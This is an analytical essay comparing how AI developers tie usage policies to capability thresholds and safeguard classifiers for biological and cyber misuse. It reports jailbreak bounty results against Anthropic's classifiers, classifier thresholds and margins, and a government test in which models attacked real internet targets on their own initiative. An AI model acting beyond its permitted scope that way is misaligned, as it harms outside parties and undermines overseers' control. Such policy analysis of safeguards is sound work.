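Anthropic separates known weapons from novel ones because attackers need different kinds of help with each. Someone with a science degree who wants to make a known agent can rely on precedent but lacks practical skill. Many people have such a degree, so even modest coaching from a model could matter across a large user base.

The threshold for novel weapons assumes a team that already has money, a laboratory and trained staff, but lacks the expertise of the few hundred people who could guide it through designing a new agent, testing it and preparing it for release. Few teams fit this description, but some may work for governments. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, on one of its 2026 models, cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. In the formula, *m* is tiny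 and *D* is very large.

Skilled teams also know how to present a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic illustrates the overlap between the two with captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that only recognises recipes for known agents would probably miss such a team, which may be why Anthropic plans to extend its protections to more uses at this threshold. For the industry as a whole, it goes further and recommends that developers be able to argue that even well-funded attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model. It also recommends that they secure the model roughly to the research organisation RAND's SL4 level, which GovAI describes as protection against theft by states.

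Anthropic rewrote its definition of the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its models might give those attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new definition, which means they might well have met the old one.

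Anthropic said it made the change to track the danger more closely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objected that the new wording covers substitution for scarce expertise but leaves out other ways a model could help. The logic of thresholds supports his objection, because a model that doubles a skilled team's chance of success adds the same expected harm whether it replaces a specialist or helps the one the team already has. Anthropic can answer that a line at "significant help" is hard to apply to experts, who get some help from any good research tool. But that only makes the new line more convenient, and the new line also requires less of the company.

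Judging whether a model has reached the new threshold is difficult. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later Anthropic model, agrees with the company that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the novel-weapons threshold. (Anthropic already treats it and several other models as over the known-weapons threshold.) The reviewers were less satisfied with the evidence. Anthropic relied mostly on the opinions of experts, possibly fewer than ten, about the model's strategic judgement and technical guidance. Three of them assessed chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimated that human participants in an automated test of RNA sequence design had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks before release.

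### Findings and precautions

Until May 2025, Anthropic had released all its models under baseline protections, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. Claude Opus 4 was the first to get a stricter set, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these protections, but its framework required them if the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold. The company also wanted to practise using them before they became essential. It added classifiers trained on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations, rewards for people who found jailbreaks, and more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that stealing the model's very large weights would take long enough for someone to notice.

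Nine months later, Anthropic still could not settle the question. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, especially since stronger models were available by the time such studies ended.

OpenAI's decision on biology was also a precaution. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level, OpenAI announced more safeguards and testing. It first treated a model as High in July, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI acknowledged it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, without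 definitive evidence that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish.

Google sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level to give itself time to prepare. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google responded with further testing and precautionary safeguards, but did not conclude that either model had reached the critical level.

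OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, based on several days of internal tests and on experts' assessments. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. As a precaution, OpenAI moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitors that read its written reasoning and could trigger a security response. By 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, given suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing every stage.

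The clearest finding concerns cyberattacks, probably because developers can test them directly. They can have a model attack real software in a closed environment and see whether the attack works. They can't test a biological weapon that way, so they have to infer the danger from exams, partial laboratory tasks and expert opinion.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The framework requires a halt to development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and the 2025 version contains no such standard. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, planned to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. This may well satisfy the rule, if the controls announced on 7 August were the start of the missing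 standard. But OpenAI was writing that standard while deciding whether its own model met it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was revising the framework. (Astra had no part in that breach, which hit a site for sharing AI models.)

The threshold affected the release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would restrict the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Under a usage policy alone, the company would have had no reason to withhold those features from customers who had broken no rules.

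### From lists of controls to arguments for safety

For more than two years, Anthropic kept the if-then form of its first framework, which required specific protections at each level of model ability. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. Anthropic had defined ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

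In October 2024, Anthropic replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It also began to define ASL-3 by what the protections had to achieve instead of by specific measures. The February 2026 rewrite of its framework took the same approach to future models. At the known-weapons threshold, a developer should now make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model. According to the framework, this argument will probably require safeguards that are hard to jailbreak, among other things. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but it presents the strong argument as a recommendation for the whole industry.

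Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had found lists of controls for future models too rigid. It had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would lead governments and rivals to act, but the results of biology tests were too ambiguous to make a strong public case. Some of the protections it had considered for later levels might be impossible for one company to provide. For example, RAND had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Above all, Anthropic argued that total risk depends on every developer, so if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

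The old promises also gave Anthropic an incentive to underrate its models. As GovAI points out in its analysis of the rewrite, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause.

GovAI's main criticism is that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and then justifies releasing the model anyway would not have that effect. The new system also relies heavily on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. Other companies may treat the change as permission to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

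Defenders of the rewrite reply that the old promise was weaker than it sounded. From its second version, the framework allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Keeping the promise and then using that exception would have encouraged the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. GovAI therefore came to prefer that Anthropic change the commitment openly rather than retain one it would not keep, and noted that none of the existing protections became weaker. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The current framework also promises a delay in some cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. These arguments address the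 charge of dishonesty better than the charge of danger, because a company that is free to pause may also decide not to.

Early attempts to establish safety by argument have had mixed results. The part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research concluded that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Automated research is a different danger from biological weapons, but the method was the same, and it allowed an outside reviewer with access to unpublished material to identify where the reasoning fell short.

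In a more serious gap, The Next Web reported, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking had also turned off the records that would have shown the problem. Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations, had staff read the most worrying ones, and found no clearly concerning misuse. It considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. But the February report had not covered these platforms, and Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed then from very low to low.

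Critics can't blame this failure entirely on the rewrite, because the gap opened nine months earlier, when the older, more detailed requirements were in force. The failure does expose a weakness in calculations like the one above, which treat the share of malicious users as fixed even though plotters can choose where to look for help. At a fixed share, 50,000 contractors would on average include almost no plotters, because they are a tiny group compared with 100 million customers. But Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and someone who knew the filters were off would have had good reason to apply.

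Whether a developer uses lists or arguments, it still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic wants a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly" more likely to cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In the worked example, the developer needed to stop 99% of plotters only because it had decided to accept 50 expected deaths a year. With a limit of 500, stopping 90% would have been enough.

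## The case that the two work as one system

Defenders of the present arrangement argue that the usage policy and the capability threshold complement each other. In their view, the policy sets the rule, the threshold determines how reliably the developer must enforce it, and the classifier enforces the rule to that standard.

Anthropic forbids users from asking any of its models how to make a known pathogen spread more easily. With a weak model, training it to refuse may be enough protection, because an answer that slips through is of little use to anyone. Once a model could coach a science graduate through the work, Anthropic adds classifiers and the rest of its ASL-3 protections, which make the same rule much harder to get around.

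Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives an idea of how much harder. When the company first promised these protections, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. It later invited the public to attack an early version of its classifiers by extracting answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four spent an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. The classifiers Anthropic then deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat.

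The threshold required Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards but set no numerical target, so the company decided how far to go. It thought it could not put a credible number on the risk, so it interpreted its own requirement as a duty to place "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to a weapon. It expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. A stricter reader of the same framework could have demanded no more than one day in a hundred.

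### Where the documents refer to each other

Cross-references between the two documents are some evidence that developers designed them as one system. Anthropic's were clearest before it rewrote its framework in February 2026. The older framework's baseline standard, which Anthropic quotes in full in its safeguards report, required the company to enforce a usage policy that restricted at least catastrophic and other severe harms. For a model that might have crossed the known-weapons threshold, Anthropic kept enforcing this policy and added classifiers.

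The link is looser in the current version. In its row on known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict the model's behaviour "and/or" quickly detect and act on violations of the usage policy, so a developer could follow the recommendation without relying on the usage policy at all. This is also only an industry-wide recommendation, and Anthropic does not list enforcement of the usage policy among the ASL-3 protections it promises to maintain itself. A defender can reply that Anthropic built those protections on top of the older baseline, so they include enforcement of the usage policy. That is a fair reading, but it depends on a standard from a superseded version.

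The framework refers to usage policies in two other places. In the introduction, Anthropic leaves "other concerns" to its usage policy, so the two documents seem to cover separate subjects rather than work together on one. In the row on automated research, the framework recommends that developers adopt an internal usage policy for employees and contractors, with controls strong enough to stop even the chief executive from getting round it. This recommendation does combine a rule about conduct with strong enforcement, but the rule doesn't apply to customers.

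Anthropic's usage policy allows for classifiers that block more than the policy forbids, since it does not treat a block as proof of a violation. It also gives the classifiers contractual backing by banning customers from bypassing guardrails or spreading work over several accounts to avoid them. A security tester who jailbreaks Claude to write an attack on her own server therefore breaks the policy, even though she is allowed to attack the server. In effect, the classifier's boundary has become part of her contract, even where it is stricter than the rule on hacking. Yet Anthropic's rules on weapons and computer systems do not mention capability thresholds, so she would not learn from them why the boundary is where it is.

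OpenAI makes the connection more explicit. In an appendix to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI describes three arguments a developer could use to show that malicious users will not cause severe harm with a model at the High level:

- Users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, because it refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Monitoring catches malicious users before they do too much damage.
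- Only trustworthy people have access.

Usage policies are part of the last two, monitoring and controlling access. OpenAI's examples of monitoring include blocking people and organisations that violate its usage policies, with permanent bans where necessary. To control access, it suggests, for example, special usage policies that reserve the more dangerous abilities for trusted customers.

OpenAI also suggests ways to test these safeguards, such as measuring how many accounts a hired attacker can open without detection, or how long OpenAI staff take to fix a new jailbreak. Under the usage policy alone, a ban is a penalty for the customer, but the framework also makes it a safeguard whose failure rate OpenAI can measure. Such measurements would partly supply the standard of enforcement that usage policies lack. However, OpenAI calls the list illustrative and was already revising the framework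 in August 2026.

The April 2025 revision of the framework is another sign that OpenAI thinks of the documents together. The company removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks with thresholds because persuasion did not fit the criteria for severe harm. It said it would still address persuasion, partly through its usage rules, which ban using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying.

New laws have made this division less clear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to satisfy California's law and the EU's code of practice, covers harmful manipulation again. It also counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it tailors safeguards to a model's capability and uses classifiers, human review and investigations to check whether they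 are enough. The document's passages on risk levels and safeguards do not mention usage policies. For manipulation, though, OpenAI thinks testing before release may work less well than monitoring afterward, which is similar to how a company enforces rules of conduct.

The case for a link at Google is weaker. Google's prohibited use policy does not mention biological weapons, so it could hardly supply the definition that a classifier for pathogen work needs. Google's framework calls for an argument that the risk is low enough. Enforcing the policy could be part of that argument, but the framework does not make the policy the source of the rule.

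### What Fable 5's cyber classifiers block

A set of classifiers for Claude Fable 5 is the fullest public example of the two standards combined in one tool. Anthropic described the classifiers when it made the model available again after its withdrawal in June 2026. They sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends | Position under the usage policy |
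|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems; hiding malware from antivirus software; moving stolen data to an attacker's device | Block | Mostly forbidden |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses); developing exploits, which are working attacks on a flaw; escaping from a virtual machine; finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users | Allowed with the system owner's permission |
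| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; research on the dark web; finding flaws that other tools can find; testing encryption protocols | Answer many, block a large fraction | Mostly allowed, though looking for flaws requires permission |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws; secure coding; analysing logs; taking malware apart to see how it works; security training | Answer | Allowed |

Anthropic puts an activity in the prohibited category if it is overtly criminal, could do very great harm, or helps attackers far more than it helps defenders. The company acknowledges that security staff regularly do some of these things, such as testing whether an intruder could evade antivirus software. It blocks them anyway because they are common in real attacks and can do great damage.

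Anthropic says that whether a high-risk activity is legitimate work or an attack depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. Most of the hacking clauses in its usage policy also depend on authorisation. A classifier cannot determine from a request for an exploit whether the user has a signed contract with the system's owner, so Anthropic blocks the request even if the user has one, unless they have verified access.

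Requests near the boundary are harder to classify. As an invented example, suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100, and Anthropic blocks everything above 80. It might miss 10% of requests for exploits and block 1% of harmless requests. If Anthropic lowers the cutoff to 50, it might miss only 2% of the exploit requests but block 12% of the harmless ones. The requests that score between 50 and 80 are the safety margin. Most are probably harmless, and Anthropic would prefer to answer many of them, but it blocks them so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

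Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. An administrator who asks for a scan of her company's public servers might therefore get an answer from an older Claude model but be blocked by Fable 5, even though she has the same permission and the same usage policy applies. Defenders of the one-system view see this as the intended result. A harmful request that the safeguards miss can do more damage when the model is more capable, so the developer accepts more false positives in enforcing the same rule.

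Fallback can reduce this problem by sending a blocked request to a less capable model instead of leaving it unanswered. The administrator would still get help with her scan, just not from the model whose abilities cause the concern. Anthropic's description of the four categories mentions only blocking, not fallback, but considering fallback helps show which standard applies to a request. A weaker model can safely answer if the only concern is what the strongest model would add. Helping with ransomware, however, would break the usage policy whichever model did it. A developer that used fallback for every blocked request would have to rely on the weaker model to refuse the forbidden ones.

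### Uplift in a single request

Anthropic's most unusual limit is on how complex a software flaw Fable 5 should find. Anthropic intends the model to find flaws that other widely available models can find, but not the very complex ones that usually only top security experts would spot.

Anthropic allows the search because it believes defenders gain more from learning about a flaw than attackers do. It points out that security professionals and the US government have long taken this view of responsible disclosure. But attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a published report or a fix, so Anthropic blocks the automatic production of exploits. It also worries that a jailbreak could let attackers use Fable 5 to find kinds of flaws that no other model can. If many models can already find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it mainly prevents the owner from fixing it.

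Suppose a retailer asks Fable 5 to check the code of its own online shop. One flaw, which ordinary scanners detect, lets visitors type database commands into the search box. Another appears only when three parts of the payment system act in an unusual order, and no other available model detects it. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to report the search-box flaw and wants the classifiers to stop it from finding the payment flaw, even though the retailer made a single request and has the same right to look for both.

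The usage policy cannot explain that difference, which depends on uplift, meaning what the answer adds to the tools people already have. Anthropic is trying to estimate something like the *Δp* of the expected-harm formula for each answer rather than for the whole model. A classifier cannot make that estimate from the request alone, since the request is identical in both cases. It would need clues from the code, or from the answer as Fable 5 writes it, and Anthropic does not explain which it uses. Presumably the classifier learns to recognise complexity and uses it as a sign that other models would fail.

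What Anthropic blocks also depends partly on how careful its competitors are. If a competitor releases a model that can find the payment flaw, the same request becomes low risk, even though Anthropic has not changed its usage policy and the retailer has done nothing differently.

OpenAI's framework allows a similar adjustment. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic sets no such conditions in its description of the cyber classifiers. The stakes are lower there because Anthropic is deciding which flaws its model may report, while OpenAI's rule could loosen protection against a whole category of danger.

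### Four combinations

Since the usage policy and the classifiers draw different lines, there are four possible combinations, and each has real examples.

| | The cyber classifiers aim to block it | The cyber classifiers do not aim to block it |
|---|---|---|
| **The usage policy forbids it** | Ransomware to extort money from a hospital | A fake investment pitch to cheat pensioners, without malware |
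| **The usage policy permits it** | An exploit to test a bank's server with the bank's permission | A repair for a flaw that the software's maker has already identified |

Ransomware and the repair are easy cases because both standards give the same result. Supporters of the one-system view say the bank's tester is blocked because the classifier cannot check that the bank agreed, and a mistake could give an intruder a working attack. They say the investment pitch is outside the cyber classifiers' scope because, as with most fraud, a powerful model adds little and the damage falls well short of a catastrophe. Anthropic still forbids the pitch and can enforce the rule by other means. Some activities outside the cyber classifiers' scope have their own classifiers, though Anthropic does not specify which.

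The ransomware cell shows that uplift is only part of the test. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from writing any ransomware, mainly because ransomware has so little defensive use. Criminals had ransomware long before language models, and other models can presumably write some of it. If Anthropic judged ransomware as it judges the search for flaws, it would ask whether Fable 5 could write something that other models could not. The same classifiers therefore handle some requests according to the kind of act and others according to what the model adds, which is good evidence that Anthropic used both ways of thinking in designing them.

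It is weaker evidence that the usage policy supplies the rule. A hospital's security team might want mock ransomware to test the hospital's backups. The usage policy exempts testing and tool development on systems the user owns, so it seems to allow this work, but the classifiers are meant to block it as "prohibited use." A stranger who searches the hospital's website for a simple flaw without permission breaks the usage policy, but the classifiers may let the request through as low risk. Anthropic apparently means different things by "prohibited" in the two places. A customer who assumed that the classifiers enforced the usage policy would misjudge both cases.

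### Design or convergence

This overlap could come from a common design. It could also arise if one team needed to enforce the usage policy, another needed to satisfy the framework, and both chose the same tool because it was the best available.

Some of the history supports the case for convergence. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a paper from an industry body for frontier developers, compares the safeguards in its members' frameworks. All of the frameworks mention training models to refuse and automatically monitoring inputs and outputs, but only some mention custom-trained classifiers. The Forum adds that the frameworks do not specify which of these techniques are well suited to biological risks. Companies with quite different usage policies had arrived at much the same list, as one would expect if they were drawing on the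 same tools. OpenAI was already using automated monitoring to enforce its usage policy in November 2022, before it first published its capability thresholds in the Preparedness Framework in December 2023.

Anthropic's biology safeguards look more deliberately designed. In October 2024, seven months before putting them into service, Anthropic published a plan with four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a procedure for responding to jailbreaks. It planned to update the classifiers using what it learned from monitoring and reported jailbreaks. It also planned to judge applicants for looser safeguards by how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. By May 2025, Anthropic was also checking whether these applicants complied with its policies, so a customer's conduct could affect which safeguards applied to them.

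Even here, the rule came from Anthropic's threat models, not its usage policy. These models describe how someone might carry out an attack, and Anthropic developed them with outside specialists, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It trained the classifiers to stop the uses that worried it in those models, so its framework influenced what the classifiers blocked as well as how strong they had to be. A more accurate one-system argument would be that the usage policy forbids a broad range of conduct, while the framework identifies the part that needs the most protection and adds a margin around it. The two would still be coordinated, but the usage policy would have a smaller role than its defenders usually claim.

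Cybersecurity is an awkward case for both versions. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so it cannot have used one to decide how strong Fable 5's cyber classifiers should be. It evidently considered the model's abilities anyway, since it made the margin larger and blocks the search for flaws that other models would miss. OpenAI does have a cyber threshold, and Astra's possible Critical rating led it to expand its tests of how well the safeguards resisted attack. The best public example of uplift affecting individual requests and the best example of a cyber threshold strengthening safeguards therefore come from different companies.

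Recent changes point towards closer coordination, although the evidence is indirect. Anthropic added a separate usage rule on modifying biological agents four months after its current framework took effect. Under that framework, Anthropic plans to extend safeguards to more uses at the novel-weapons threshold, and a broader classifier would need a broader usage rule. But Anthropic might equally have added the rule after seeing how customers used its models. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, OpenAI now presents its protections as one sequence that runs from training to release and includes both monitoring and safeguards that block requests. However, a company can describe its safeguards as a sequence even if it built them separately.

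Public documents can show what a company forbids and what it intends its classifiers to block, but they reveal much less about how staff chose the boundary. Anthropic explains that a larger margin makes it more confident of catching harmful requests, but not how it chose the size for Fable 5. It may have measured the model's abilities and worked out how many missed requests it could tolerate, which would be strong evidence of a single system. Or it may have wanted to be especially careful with a model that had just been withdrawn. The published margin is consistent with either explanation.

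## The case that the two are inconsistent

Critics can draw much of their case from Anthropic's own documents. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy has no capability threshold for cyberattacks. If usage policies and capability thresholds formed one system, a developer that built its strongest safeguards against a danger would presumably also have a threshold for it.

### The missing cyber threshold

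The usage policy has eight clauses on attacking computers and networks, but the table of thresholds in version 3.4 of the framework has no row for such attacks. Version 3.4 was still the latest version Anthropic listed in mid-November 2026.

The risk of cyberattacks has nevertheless shaped how Anthropic releases its models. In April 2026, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. When it later launched Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". A small group of defenders got the same underlying model under the name Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic described that version's cybersecurity abilities as the strongest of any model in the world. Everyone else got Fable 5, with what Anthropic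 calls the strongest safeguards it has ever applied to a model. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards.

Some of those safeguards concern biology, where the framework has thresholds. But Anthropic chose cyber defenders for the restricted release, and it wrote that Mythos 5's hacking abilities made the model uniquely attractive to malicious users. It acted as though the model had crossed a cyber threshold, even though the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't have one.

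Each Risk Report must cover at least the dangers in the table, discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the relevant thresholds, and assess the risk that remains after safeguards. Because the table has no row for cyberattacks, the framework doesn't require this for them. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to catch up if a competitor finds a much better safeguard against Anthropic's "prioritized risks" that the company could adopt at similar or lower cost. It isn't clear that this promise would apply if OpenAI found a low-cost and far better way to stop hackers.

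A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), argues that cyberattacks drove more of the changes in that report than any other danger, although the report gives them no chapter or risk rating. Cyberattacks also affected Anthropic's decisions on monitoring and on how long to keep customers' data. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten runs, models attacked or otherwise acted against real targets on the internet, and 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5, which the institute was testing without its normal safeguards. Mainly because of this, Anthropic raised its rating for a different danger, misalignment, from very low to low.

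Anthropic's framework can sensibly place a model that attacks strangers on its own initiative under the heading of misalignment. That heading doesn't cover a criminal who tells a model to attack, which is the case the usage policy is about, and the framework has no row for hacking done at a customer's request.

Without a published threshold, outsiders also struggle to tell why safeguards change. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports the cyber tests separately from those under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The new model was the strongest at hacking that Anthropic had released, so the company gave Fable 5.1 a wide safety margin. Yet it also let all users search source code for flaws, which it had restricted in Fable 5. Both decisions may be right, since defenders gain a lot from finding flaws first. But the Responsible Scaling Policy sets no level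 of ability at which Anthropic would have to restrict these searches again.

### Anthropic's reasons

In October 2024, Anthropic seems to have been undecided. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on that year's version, the company said that cyber operations "require significant investigation". On 13 February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the first report in its series on applying frameworks to a particular danger. The report covers cyberattacks and discusses, among other things, how to tell which safeguards are sufficient. Eleven days later, Anthropic's rewritten framework took effect without a cyber row.

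An appendix to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) comes closest to an explanation. It gives the company's criteria for choosing which dangers to study. Anthropic prefers to study a few risks closely rather than many superficially. It favours risks that combine large damage with high likelihood and in which AI plays a clear part, and gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging. It also thinks prevention matters most where early warning signs are hard to get. The appendix mentions cyberattacks only as something the company's threat intelligence staff monitor.

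Anthropic doesn't apply these criteria to cyberattacks there, but it easily could. Cyberattacks are common, but none has done damage on the scale of COVID-19, and a developer can learn from early cases, which it couldn't do with a pandemic.

Mowshowitz says he understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but he finds their exclusion odd and thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. The criteria partly support him, because they make an exception where there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the historical pattern. One such reason seems to be that Mythos 5, according to Anthropic, can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

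Anthropic does grade models' cyber abilities in another document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The framework, written for SB 53 and other legal requirements, covers cyber offence along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and it sorts models' abilities into tiers. These tiers apparently work much like thresholds, since the system card for Fable 5.1 refers to a "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation.

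But this defence is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of what best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. For cyberattacks, the policy covers less than the document Anthropic wrote to satisfy regulators.

Anthropic's advice to lawmakers also now goes further than its own policy. In 2025, it proposed a federal law requiring developers to explain how they manage serious risks. Its summary of the proposal listed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and misaligned models, but not cyberattacks. In a new proposal in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed both offensive cyber operations and biological weapons among four risks that developers should have to test for, under an agency with the power to act on the results. The following month, it issued version 3.4 of its own framework, which left out offensive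 cyber operations.

### Six developers compared

Anthropic's gap is unusual among the largest developers, but it isn't the only mismatch. The table compares six companies. The entries for Meta and xAI describe their 2025 documents, and Meta's usage rules are those for its downloadable Llama models. The last row is for Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that was not among the twelve companies Zhu counted as having a framework in September 2026. Its usage entries refer to the licence for Kimi K2, released in 2025.

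| Developer | Biology in the usage policy | Biology threshold | Cyber in the usage policy | Cyber threshold | Radiological and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ban on weapons and on certain changes to agents | Two levels | Eight clauses, most of them about permission | None in the Responsible Scaling Policy; tiers in the compliance framework | Usage ban; compliance framework only |
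| OpenAI | Ban on weapons | High and Critical | Ban on breaching others' systems and on malicious activity | High and Critical | Usage ban; a topic for research, with no threshold |
| Google DeepMind | General bans on terrorism and illegal activity | One level | Ban on content that facilitates phishing or malware | One level | General bans; same threshold as biology |
| Meta | Ban that refers to US weapons law | Yes | Ban on malicious code | Yes | Ban on nuclear uses; no threshold |
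| xAI | Ban on weapons | Limit on harmful answers | General ban on illegal activity | Limit on harmful answers | Ban on weapons of mass destruction; same limit |
| Moonshot AI | None in the licence | None published | None in the licence | None published | None in either |

Google's usage policy does not mention biological weapons, which is the reverse of Anthropic's problem. The omission matters less because Google's general bans cover them.

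xAI's entry is odd in a different way. Its 2025 framework accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests it is supposed to refuse. That measures the safeguard and not the ability behind it. A much more dangerous model could pass as long as it refused equally often, even though each answer that slipped through would do more damage.

A company can have thresholds for both biological and cyber misuse without making clear how it will apply them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found no clear mapping between OpenAI's capability levels and specific tests or numerical limits, so two careful people could read the same cyber results and disagree about whether a model had reached the High level.

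Several companies treat radiological and nuclear weapons differently in their usage policies and their capability thresholds. Anthropic's usage policy bans work on these weapons in some detail, including uranium enrichment and device design. In 2025 its thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but the current table has rows only for chemical and biological weapons. This may be because the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply. If so, the model adds little and the usage rule is enough. That reasoning applies less well to a radiological device, which needs only radioactive material and a way to spread it, though it would also kill far fewer people than a pandemic.

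Anthropic also uses different baselines for the two main dangers. It compares Claude with the best models of 2023 for novel biological weapons, and with other current models for software flaws. If a rival released a model that could guide a team through designing a new toxin, Anthropic still wouldn't discount Claude's ability to do the same, whereas a rival's ability to find a software flaw is a reason to let Claude find it too.

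Still, a company might sensibly want to use both baselines, since a fixed one shows how dangerous AI has become since 2023 and a moving one shows what blocking a particular answer would achieve today. Anthropic promises in its framework to acknowledge a significant absolute risk when its own contribution to that risk is small. But that promise applies to its Risk Reports, which do not have to rate cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, the public mostly sees the comparison with the moving baseline, which gets more lenient as competitors catch up.

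### Government customers

Anthropic's usage policy allows the company to tailor the restrictions in contracts with certain government customers to their public mission and legal authority. Anthropic must first judge that those restrictions and the accompanying safeguards are adequate to limit the potential harm. The list of prohibitions that "apply to all users" therefore has an exception for some governments.

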